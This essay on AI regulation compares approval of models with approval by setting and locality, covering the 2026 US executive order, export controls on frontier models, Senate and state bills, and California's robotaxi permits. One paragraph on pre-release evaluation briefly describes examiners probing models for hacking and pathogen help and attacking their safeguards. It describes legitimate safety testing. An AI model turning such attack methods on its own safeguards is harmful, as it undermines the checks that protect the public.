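# Approving AI by Setting and Locality Instead of Approving Models

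## What can be approved: a model, a product, a use or a place

A government that wants to check artificial intelligence before it does harm can examine an AI model once, before release, and then let people use it for whatever they like. Or it can examine particular uses, such as a robotaxi service in one city, software that reads heart scans, or a program that renews prescriptions in one state. Regulators were approving uses and places long before AI, for medicines, nuclear reactors and taxi services. Approval of AI models has much less precedent, and governments still disagree about whether to require it.

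The choice of what to approve matters because a general-purpose model, one that can perform many unrelated tasks, appears in many places. Google's Gemini family is one example.

### One family of models, three settings

Google's programmers use Gemini to write software. AI now generates 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 25 percent in October 2024, and human developers review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. A mistake that slips past the reviewers might crash a service or open it to intruders, harming users who may live anywhere and will rarely learn which model wrote the faulty line. In the United States, no agency has to approve ordinary software before a company ships it.

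Google also built AMIE, a research system for medical conversations, on Gemini. One part of AMIE talks with the patient while a slower part checks hundreds of pages of clinical guidelines and drug listings and plans treatment over several visits. In a blinded study, specialist physicians compared its plans with those of 21 primary care doctors. AMIE matched the doctors on overall reasoning and did better on precision and on keeping to guidelines (Schaekermann, 2026, *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health conditions*). The patients were actors, so the study measured the quality of the plans but not recovery. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Saab, Stutz and colleagues, 2026) lists safe prescribing among the abilities that earlier research on language models had left underexplored. The hazard is that a patient gets the wrong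 drug or dose. This concerns both the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including some software, and the state boards that license doctors and pharmacists.

The third use is on the street. Waymo, Google's sister company, runs robotaxis and trains one component of their driving software with Gemini. That component interprets unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand at a crash site, and passes high-level hints to the rest of the system. It is too slow to steer the car, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), so faster software does that, and a separate safety layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. If the whole system fails, the car may hit a pedestrian who never chose to ride in it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets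 federal vehicle standards, the state decides whether the car may operate, and in some places the city also has authority.

The systems in these examples share a model, Gemini, but each modifies or adds to it. Waymo fine-tunes its component, training it further on its own driving data, as Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains, and AMIE adds its own components around Gemini. An official who examined only Gemini would miss these additions. *Response to Consultation*, which Certavixx Technologies submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, describes a bank that uses one unchanged model to draft research summaries, recommend credit decisions to a human underwriter, and execute payments. A bad summary wastes an analyst's afternoon, but a bad payment loses money outright. Certavixx concludes that controls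 should depend on the authority a bank gives a system.

### Models, systems, settings and the people responsible

A model is the trained AI, which companies can build into many different products. An AI system is a product or service that contains one or more models, together with the interface, the safeguards and any hardware. The European Commission, in its guidance on the EU's AI Act, counts an interface as a component of a system, so adding a chat window to a model is enough to make it part of a system.

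A system's setting is its purpose, its users, and the place and conditions in which it operates. Changing any of these changes the setting, even if the software stays the same. For example, a dosing assistant that hospital pharmacists use on a ward is in a different setting when the same company offers it to patients at home at night.

A developer builds a model or a system, and a deployer puts it to use. Google develops AMIE, and a clinic that adopted it would be the deployer. One company can be both, as Waymo is when it runs a taxi service with its own driving system. EU law uses "provider" for roughly the developer's role, but a provider can also be a body that has somebody else develop the system and then markets it under its own name, according to the table of definitions from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that deciding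 how much control over the outsourced work makes a company a provider requires careful legal reading. These roles matter because a duty that falls on developers may not apply to deployers.

### Approval and the three things people mistake for it

Prior approval means that an activity is unlawful until an official permits it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating the most capable AI models, describes a regime in which a firm cannot market a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator has seen experiments that demonstrate its safety. It traces the US version of this regime for drugs to 1937, when the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat. The liquid had been tested for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, and it contained a chemical found in antifreeze. More than 100 people died. In 1938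 Congress responded by requiring firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, which put the burden of proof on the seller and meant that safety was assessed before the public could buy the drug.

The strength of an approval requirement depends on details such as the review deadline and the evidence required. Under the 1938 law, a drug could go on sale if the FDA did not refuse it within 60 days. Amendments in 1962 extended the period to 180 days and required clinical trials of whether a drug works.

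Registration and disclosure ask much less of companies and officials than approval does. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) defines registration as giving information to the government and disclosure as giving it to the public. In their simplest form, the company can carry on once it has provided the information, and no official has to decide whether the product is good enough.

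Continuing duties, such as safety standards, audits and incident reports, apply for as long as the activity lasts. *AI Model Registries* (2024) distinguishes standards, which govern how people conduct an activity, from licences, which determine who may engage in it. American car regulation relies mostly on continuing duties. NHTSA writes standards, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet them, and the agency investigates and orders recalls when something goes wrong. This system also covers automated vehicles, and NHTSA has already overseen recalls of some, according to the Congressional Research Service. Companies that run automated vehicles must also report certain crashes under a standing federal order.

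Liability comes last, after somebody is hurt. The injured person sues, or a public prosecutor or agency brings a case, and a court decides who pays. The threat of a lawsuit may make a company careful beforehand, but the company doesn't need permission to start.

Much of what people call "approval" of AI is one of these other three tools. Sellers of medical devices sometimes display an "FDA registration certificate" with the agency's logo, but the FDA issues no such certificates and warns that listing a device in its database does not mean that it has approved, cleared or authorised the device. A maker of tow-truck bodies made a similar mistake in the early 1970s when it asked about NHTSA's approval of where it had mounted its lamps. NHTSA replied that it does not "approve" vehicles or equipment, and that the manufacturer is responsible for conformance. NHTSA still treats self-driving cars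 this way. For models, a June 2026 executive order invites AI companies to share their most advanced models with federal evaluators, and the Hoover Institution notes that the order forbids anyone to read it as mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Registration can also amount to a licence. The US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, but only after weighing the costs and benefits of each one. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) uses this as an example of how the categories blur together. A practical test is whether the company may go ahead if the official refuses or never answers. If it may, it did not need approval.

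### Approval by sector and approval by territory

Where a regime requires approval, that approval can apply to different things. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies a type of aircraft, and planes of that type may then fly all over the country. The FDA approves a drug to treat particular conditions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a company to build and run a reactor at one site. States license people, such as doctors and lawyers. AI could fit any of these patterns, which is part of why the argument over "approving AI" is hard to follow.

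A sector regulator handles one kind of activity, usually across a whole country. In the United States, the Department of Transportation covers self-driving cars, the FDA covers medical devices, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau covers lending products, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission examines AI in hiring. Guha and colleagues list eight such agencies and indicate that there are more. Each has staff who know its field and what typically goes wrong in it. None is responsible for a model apart from its use, and a use that fits no agency's field may have no regulator.

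A state or city approves by territory, so its permission stops at the border. Within its borders, it can consider almost any activity and weigh local conditions such as steep streets, snow or a shortage of doctors. Many AI systems need both sorts of permission, or face federal duties in one respect and a state permit in another. In AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework*, state transport officials describe the usual division for automated vehicles. They say the vehicle's design and performance should remain a federal matter, while states and localities should be the "primary authorities" on the rules of the road. This division is easy to state for a car with a human driver, because the car and driver are separate, but in a robotaxi the driver is part of the vehicle.

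### Federal, state and city powers in the United States

The US Constitution gives Congress a list of powers, including the power to regulate commerce between the states. The states keep a general power to protect their residents' health and safety, which lets them license doctors, register cars and regulate insurance. Cities have only the powers their state grants them, and the state can usually take those back. So a state may forbid its cities to regulate robotaxis, and Congress may forbid the states to do so.

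This displacement of a lower government's rules is called preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) explains that under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law prevails over conflicting state law, either because a statute says so outright or by implication. Preemption can be implied when Congress has occupied a whole field and left no room for state additions, when a firm cannot obey both laws at once, or when it could obey both but the state law would frustrate the federal purpose, which Duke University (2022) describes as obstacle preemption. Congress can also write a savings clause, which protects named categories of state law.

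How much state law a federal law displaces depends on whether Congress sets a ceiling or a floor. A ceiling prevents states from requiring more than federal law does, while a floor lets them require more but not less.

For AI, most of this is still unsettled. In the year to late November 2026, the main federal attempts to override state AI laws were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission, none of which is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but would still allow state rules for deployers and users. A state law's survival could then depend on whether a court classed the company as a developer.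 There is a similar dispute over robotaxis. In a letter that Holland & Knight (2026) quote, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asks for a voluntary pilot programme with "preemptive authority to avoid a patchwork of State laws".

### Six questions to ask of any approval regime

Regimes that share the word "approval" can differ on nearly everything else. Six questions bring out the differences.

1. What unit does the approval cover?
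2. Who decides?
3. On what evidence?
4. Which changes need a new approval?
5. Who can restrict or withdraw the approval?
6. What falls outside it?

A regulator can approve a model, a system, a use, a place or a company. A 2023 Senate bill by Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have licensed dominant technology platforms as companies, whatever models they ran. The choice of what to approve limits the evidence that a regulator can ask for. Crash tests work because they imitate real collisions. Guha and colleagues point out that a regulator has no such template for a general-purpose model, since nobody knows all its uses when its developer finishes it. An applicant who names one use can test for that use, but has to show that the test resembles it. The evidence also depends on who decides. An expert agency may want trial data, and a city council may want to hear from residents and taxi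 drivers.

Changes are a particular problem for AI because developers update it so often. An update may fix a fault but also alter behaviour that the regulator relied on. Certavixx proposes a fresh assessment after certain events, such as a new model version, a new tool or permission, or a different group of users. It argues that reviews on a fixed schedule come too late for a model that changes overnight and too often for a system that has not changed. A regulator who adopts this approach still has to say how large a change must be before it requires a fresh assessment.

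The agency that can stop an activity is not always the one that allowed it. NHTSA does not give robotaxi companies permission to carry passengers, but it can order a recall of vehicles that a state has allowed on its roads.

Regulators sometimes deliberately leave uses outside an approval. A robotaxi permit may cover only certain roads, hours and weather, and the authorisation of a medical device covers a stated condition and group of patients. A company needs further permission to go beyond those limits. Other gaps come from definitions. The EU's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity, so a clinic that asks a chatbot about a patient's medicines is a deployer, but a patient who asks the same chatbot the same question at home is not.

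## Approving a model before its release

A check on the model would protect the patient at home as well as the clinic, because it would happen before either could use the model. Congress has never required such a check, but in June 2026 federal officials cut off public access to two of the most capable American models and delayed the general release of a third. They did so without most of the procedure that advocates of model approval had been describing since 2023.

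### From threshold to recall

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. Markus Anderljung and colleagues developed the idea that July in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in a new model, that misuse is hard to prevent after release, and that abilities spread quickly. They wanted safety standards, reports to regulators and some means of enforcement, for which licensing was one option. *Certified Safe*, a 2024 proposal for approving frontier models, would require approval before a very large training run and again before deployment.

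An approval regime needs a threshold because no regulator can examine every model. Computing power is the easiest thing to measure, because a developer knows it before training begins. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which his successor revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and California later put the same number into law. But developers keep finding ways to reach the same abilities with less computing power, so a fixed number misses some later models that are just as capable. A threshold based on capabilities tracks the danger more closely, but nobody can apply it until the model exists. A threshold based on company revenue exempts start-ups and universities from the paperwork, but it also exempts a small firm that builds something dangerous.

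Next, examiners test the model by asking it to break into a computer system or guide a novice through making a pathogen, preferably using a version without the safeguards that make it refuse. Then they attack the safeguards on the version that the public would get. A failed attempt is harder to interpret than a successful one, because users may later find better prompts or connect the model to better tools.

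A regulator then has to decide whether to approve the model, by a set standard and within a deadline. The law must also assign the burden of proof, requiring either the developer to show that the model is safe enough, as a drug company does for a drug, or the government to show that it is too dangerous. It is almost as important for the law to specify what happens if the regulator doesn't respond. Under the 1938 drug law, an application was approved automatically after 60 days without a response.

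An official who approves a model can attach conditions, such as releasing it only to vetted customers or monitoring it for misuse. The power to recall the model lets officials act on problems the tests missed. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can switch it off for everybody. But if the developer has published the weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work, a recall affects only the people who choose to comply.

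Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell asked in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) how well drug approval would carry over to AI. They found that it fits badly in several places, because regulators would struggle to define the product, nobody can reliably estimate the odds of harm, and several companies may share the work of building and running one system. They didn't reject the idea, but thought regulators would first have to learn from lighter rules and better tests. Their paper and Anderljung's predate any American attempt to control the release of a particular model.

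### The executive order of 2 June

That attempt began after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under section 3, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark of cyber ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early.

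Government access lasts up to 30 days and comes before the release to trusted partners, so the end of that period is not the date of public release. The threshold covers only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would fall below it. The order sets no standard for refusing a release, and section 3(c) disclaims any mandatory licensing, so a company could release a model even if the government objected.

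Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, saw the framework of a workable regime in the order and regretted that it was not mandatory. The order probably could not have been mandatory, because a compulsory permit scheme would need authority from an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and the order invokes neither. According to the analysis on the legal site Just Security that raised this problem, the courts would probably block a scheme without such authority.

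### Two models withdrawn and one held back

Ten days after the order, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. The general public lost access too. Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so a company that cannot check each user's nationality may have to shut out everyone. That would explain the wider loss of access, though it is an inference. The restriction lasted until 1 July.

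Next, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, after showing the government its plans for the model and giving officials the partners' names. It said the government had asked for this. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, reported that OpenAI objected to making this kind of government access "the long-term default". Altman, who had asked the Senate for a licensing agency three years earlier, called the limited launch "bad news". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report that the administration gave OpenAI the green light for a broad launch on 8 July.

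The White House says it finished the voluntary framework on 1 August, but has not published it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued on 1 September to obtain the framework and to learn which companies are participating and what legal authority the framework has. In October the framework was still secret. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) listed questions that outsiders still could not answer, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

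### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, who wrote the Lawfare article, had made the argument in August for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank where he is a vice president. He concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime, but argues that the steps together do, because the administration now determines what standard a model must meet, who sees it early and when the public may have it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June. Its author had predicted when Trump signed the order that the voluntary programme would really be compulsory, and took the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof.

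No rule required Anthropic to get permission before it released Fable, and what happened on 12 June was closer to a recall. No statute obliged OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 either, but OpenAI had just watched the Commerce Department shut down a competitor's product, which gave it good reason to treat a request as an instruction. A voluntary examination backed by a power of recall can achieve most of what a licence requirement would. Conner's description is therefore right about the practical effect, although the order's denial is accurate about the law.

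For the companies this may be worse than a real licence. A drug company knows what kind of evidence the FDA wants and can challenge a refusal in court, while a model developer in 2026 faces a classified threshold and an unpublished framework. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in comments to Politico that PYMNTS reported. He blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts the work requires.

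Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner notes that since February the Defense Department has been fighting to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a separate dispute from the export controls. He imagines an administration naming one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election but not the other's. He acknowledges that another administration might have restricted Mythos too. He wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

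### The Senate draft

Senators were discussing something similar by September. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that negotiators wanted to let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. The bill would apply only to the most advanced models, whose developers would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could challenge a block in federal court. The draft would also stop states from enforcing some of their own laws on such risks.

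Three days later, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not determine what "reasonable" would mean. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, wrote that nobody had published the bill's text and that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted the national laboratories to test whether models could aid cyberattacks or the development of biological or nuclear weapons.

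As reported, this is a veto, which is weaker than an FDA-style approval because a developer could release its model unless the government acted. The veto's strength would depend largely on who has to go to court. If the company must sue to lift a block, the block stays in place while the judges deliberate, and in a fast market a few months' delay may do most of the harm to the company. If the government must persuade a judge first, the model may be public before anyone rules.

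The talks did not get that far and had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said there was no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait for the weeks between the November election and the new Congress. Trump had already suggested that he would not sign new rules, saying existing powers were adequate. Meanwhile, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

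Cantwell's six principles, published in October, go beyond a single check before release and include mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). In late November, Senate Democrats were debating how to set rules quickly in the next Congress, and one senator proposed a select committee on AI (Associated Press, 2026, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). They were still at the planning stage on 4 December, when the Associated Press published *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). No federal statute gives an agency the power described in the Senate draft.

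### State laws that approve nothing

Three states have laws that regulate the developers of frontier models rather than particular uses, but these are not licensing laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers, but it does not give any official the power to delay a release.

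New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They must publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The state has opened registration for these developers, which gives it information about them but does not require an official to judge their models.

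Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor may find that a company has ignored its own promises. But an annual audit can easily come after a model's release, and the audit report does not authorize a release.

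Under all three laws, the company makes most of the decisions. It writes the framework and, within broad requirements, chooses how much risk to accept. A regulator can punish it for failing to publish or report, which is a much weaker power than refusing a model because the framework is too lax. The laws give outsiders a record to compare with the company's conduct. In this respect they are more open than the federal framework, which has more influence over releases but no public text.

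### The case for checking the model

One check of a model before its release can cover every later use. This works best for dangers that come from the model's own abilities, whoever puts it into a product. If a model can coach a novice through making a pathogen, it may do so inside a tutoring app, a laboratory assistant or a customer service bot. Regulators of those products are unlikely to look for this ability. An FDA reviewer assessing software for managing diabetes has no reason to ask whether the underlying model could attack a power grid.

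The argument for approving a model before its release is much weaker for ordinary failures. A wrong dose may come from the guidelines that a developer connected to the model, or from a nurse who misread the screen. Examining the model alone would catch neither problem. It might not even show the most dangerous things the model could do, since a later builder can attach tools that the examiners never tried. So a model check removes some hazards from every use, but leaves others.

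The other main argument is access to evidence. The developer holds the weights, the training records and the version without safeguards, and a hospital that reaches the model over the internet has none of these. Setting-level regulators usually deal with the hospital or the maker of its software, so they can't get this evidence either. There are also few developers to examine. Conner names three American companies with a clear lead, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a handful of others behind them.

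A critic can accept all this and still argue that the law should only require developers to open their models to inspectors, as the Illinois audits partly do, and leave the decision to release with the company. But inspectors may find something alarming, and officials would then need a suitable power to act on it. In June 2026 the government had reports of a dangerous ability and no power designed for the purpose, so it used export controls, which are meant for foreign sales, and cut off the American public as well. Inspection is enough if officials can deal with the harm after release. The case for approval therefore also depends on some harms coming too fast, or being too hard to undo, for officials to do that. This is plausible for a pandemic and much less so for a bad credit decision.

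### The case against, and the replies

Developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them, so recall, the last step of model approval, is impossible. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can help only at certain chokepoints. The earlier steps of approval matter more for these models because they are the last chance to prevent publication. If a government is going to approve any models in advance, the case is strongest for open-weight ones.

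The American framework appears to do the opposite, since Allen describes it as covering models whose developers do not release their code. Changing this would be difficult. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. An American licence also wouldn't bind a Chinese developer that publishes its weights from China, and RANE warns that limits on American releases may slow American companies and let Chinese rivals take the market. A licence would therefore do the most good if the dangerous model were American and well ahead of the rest, and less good as foreign open models catch up.

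A more basic objection is that harm depends on context. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor used the example of a phishing email, a message that tricks people into giving up a password. The text may look just like honest marketing. The sender and the link's destination make it phishing, and the model that drafts it has no information about either. They concluded that the main defences belong outside the model, for instance in email filters. People who want to regulate uses instead of models rely on the same reasoning. Regulators writing a rule about hiring or lending can name the people at risk and say what counts as a bad outcome, but for a general-purpose model they have to guess at both.

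This seems right for most uses of AI, and it is the main reason to approve by setting. For hacking, it is only partly right. The ability that lets a criminal find a flaw in a hospital's network also lets the hospital find and fix it, so whether the ability does harm depends on context. Under the executive order, trusted partners are meant to use early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Officials were choosing among users, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but they could do so only because the model had not yet been released to everyone, which required control at the developer. After a general release, nobody controls the context in which a model is used.

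The First Amendment may also limit the government's power to require approval before release. Courts are suspicious of any scheme that requires permission before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a quick decision, prompt review by a judge, and that the censor carry the burden of proof. It is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle 2026) recommends that any licensing regime include First Amendment protections regardless. The Senate draft did provide a way to go to court. A secret framework makes it hard to know whether such protections exist.

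Frequent updates are also a problem for model approval. If each one needs a fresh examination, the examiners will always be behind, and developers may put off fixes for known faults. If small changes are exempt, a series of them can add up to a large change that no one has examined. The June order has no rule on updates, and the reported terms of the Senate draft do not mention one. A customer that fine-tunes an approved model for its own purposes may also weaken the safeguards that the approval relied on.

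## How California approves robotaxis area by area

A company that wants to sell driverless rides in California needs permits from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the vehicle may drive itself within a stated operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, areas, speeds, hours and weather the company designed it for. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates commercial passenger carriers, decides whether the company may charge passengers there. Neither agency approves the AI model inside the car separately from the service. California has a written list of the changes to a robotaxi service that need new permission.

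The DMV rewrote its rules in April 2026. The new rules did not change the CPUC's requirements, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech (2026).

### What a company must show the DMV

A company first tests its cars with a safety driver behind the wheel, then without one, and only then applies to deploy them commercially. Light vehicles must cover 50,000 miles at each testing stage and vehicles over 10,000 pounds must cover 500,000, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must drive these miles on public roads throughout the area and conditions it is applying for. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the deployment rules, lowers the requirement to 10,000 miles for low-speed vehicles such as campus shuttles. To expand an existing permit, a company needs 25,000 more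 miles.

Fifty thousand miles of driving is weak evidence about a system's crash rate. American drivers have roughly two police-reported crashes per million miles, so an average driver has about a one in ten chance of a crash in 50,000 miles. If a system has *r* crashes per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. Driving 50,000 miles without a crash therefore rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only crash rates above 3/50,000 per mile, or 60 per million miles, which is about thirty times the human rate.

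Deaths are much rarer than crashes, so comparing death rates takes far more miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at the same confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. The test miles are more useful for finding out whether a car can cope with a particular area's hills, tram tracks and lane markings.

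The company must also describe its safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the stated use. The argument must cover part failures, situations the design misjudges even though every part works, the particular risks of machine learning, cybersecurity, and the running of the service. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), which explains the changes made after public comment, the California DMV says that no single safety standard exists for these systems, so companies choose their own standards and explain them. They describe how their evidence supports the argument but don't have to hand over all of it, and the DMV can bring in outside experts to review the description. This leaves room for new methods, but it also means the department mostly sees the evidence through the applicant's summary.

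The DMV must approve a complete application if it is satisfied that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The rules set no numerical threshold for this test and do not require the car to be safer than a human driver. Much of the application consists of certifications, such as that the car is designed to obey traffic law. An application that the DMV finds incomplete or deficient lapses after a year if the company does not fix it.

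The company must certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside the approved operational design domain (ODD), so the software enforces the boundary. It must also send local authorities a list of the roads it will use and the days and times it will operate, but this notice does not give cities a veto.

### Seven changes that need an amended permit

Once the DMV has issued a deployment permit, it lasts until the department suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up. But the company must apply for an amendment, and pay $3,275, before it makes any of these changes:

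1. moving to a different level of automation, on the standard industry scale
2. driving on a new type of road, such as freeways
3. raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour
4. driving in a new geographic area
5. removing a restriction in the permit, such as one on bad weather
6. adding a different make or model of vehicle
7. changing the days or hours of operation

The duty to seek approval for listed changes predates the 2026 rules and appears in the 2024 text in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*. An amendment requires an updated safety case as well as the extra miles.

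Because changing the driving software is not on the list, a company that keeps within the seven limits could retrain or replace much of the AI that drives the car without applying for anything. One DMV draft would have required a revised safety case within 10 business days of any material change to it. Companies objected that nobody could tell what counted as material and that reporting every change would be a burden, and the department dropped the idea. It also removed an eighth item from the list because the item might have delayed quick updates, such as one that helps firefighters disengage the driving system.

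Other provisions do deal with software. The company must certify that it will update the system when safety requires it and whenever a change in traffic law takes effect. It must also keep its maps current. If the cars are privately owned, the company must keep the driving system off public roads until the owners install the available updates. After an incident, the DMV can ask which software version the car was running. It can also immediately suspend a permit if a company deploys automated functions that it left out of its application, or if the driving system is under an open federal recall.

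So the DMV mostly learns about a bad update from what happens on the road. Companies send it crash reports, and quarterly reports on their mileage and on any driverless cars that stopped and needed help. Fixes aren't held up for review, but a faulty update can reach the whole fleet before anyone outside the company has looked at it. US regulators take a middle course with medical devices by authorising a list of future changes in advance.

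Some companies thought even this list was too long. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, complained in its *New Public Comment Letter on revised AV Rules* that adding a truck model would trigger another 250,000 miles of testing. It also objected to paying $70 to update a permit when a company changed its training programme or added vehicles to its fleet, and doubted that the department could process so many updates.

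### Credit for truck miles in other states

Before April 2026, California did not let companies test or deploy automated trucks above 10,000 pounds on its roads, so any experience they had came from elsewhere. The new rules require a truck company to drive 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one, and up to 400,000 miles from other jurisdictions may count toward each requirement. At least 100,000 of the driverless miles must be in the part of California where the company wants to operate. To amend a permit later, the company needs 250,000 miles, of which up to 200,000 may come from other jurisdictions.

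The credit depends on whether the truck drove in the "same or comparable" ODD, and the California DMV defines both terms. The same ODD has identical road types, lanes, speeds, environmental conditions and traffic. A comparable one is similar enough in relevant features, including climate, signs and road markings, to show that the truck could drive safely in California. Miles on flat desert interstate might count towards a similar route in southern California, but they would be poor evidence that the truck could handle a mountain pass in winter. The company must also report its crashes, hard braking and system failures from the out-of-state miles, as it would for testing inside the state.

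Unlike trucks, robotaxis get no credit for miles driven in other states. Waymo's miles in Phoenix can support its safety case, but they do not count towards the 25,000 miles that an expansion in California requires. The difference is partly justified because freeways vary less from state to state than city streets do. But it is harder to defend for a company's fifth city than for its first permit, because a company with a long record elsewhere has already shown a good deal about its system. A regulator could cut the cost of approving each place separately by extending the truck rule to cars, but it would then have to judge which cities are comparable.

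### The second permit, for carrying passengers

The CPUC's review builds on the DMV's. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026), the CPUC letter that approved Waymo's latest expansion, explains that the DMV is responsible for determining whether the cars can operate safely on public roads. The CPUC concentrates on passengers and requires a DMV deployment permit, insurance and a passenger safety plan.

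The plan describes how the company will protect passengers when there is no driver to handle problems. It must explain how the company will deal with hostile people inside or outside the car, help passengers find the right vehicle and get out safely, let them reach a human during the ride, and handle complaints. These measures must also work for disabled passengers. Companies offering shared rides must also plan for assault and harassment between strangers.

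A company's first application for driverless service goes to the commissioners. If the company later changes its operations in a way that materially affects the plan, it files a revised plan that staff can approve. Staff check only whether the revision meets the commission's existing requirements, and they reject protests that reopen the policy. This keeps the review short but excludes some of the objections that people in a new area care about most.

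### Waymo's approvals, 2022 to 2026

Waymo filed its first application for paid driverless rides on 12 December 2022, covering San Francisco and part of San Mateo County. The CPUC's commissioners approved it on 10 August 2023, 241 days later. Each expansion since then has needed approval from the DMV and then from CPUC staff.

| Expansion | DMV approval | Waymo files with CPUC | CPUC approval | Days between approvals |
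|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 50 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 63 |
| 18 counties in Northern and Southern California, and the new Ojai vehicle | 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 266 |

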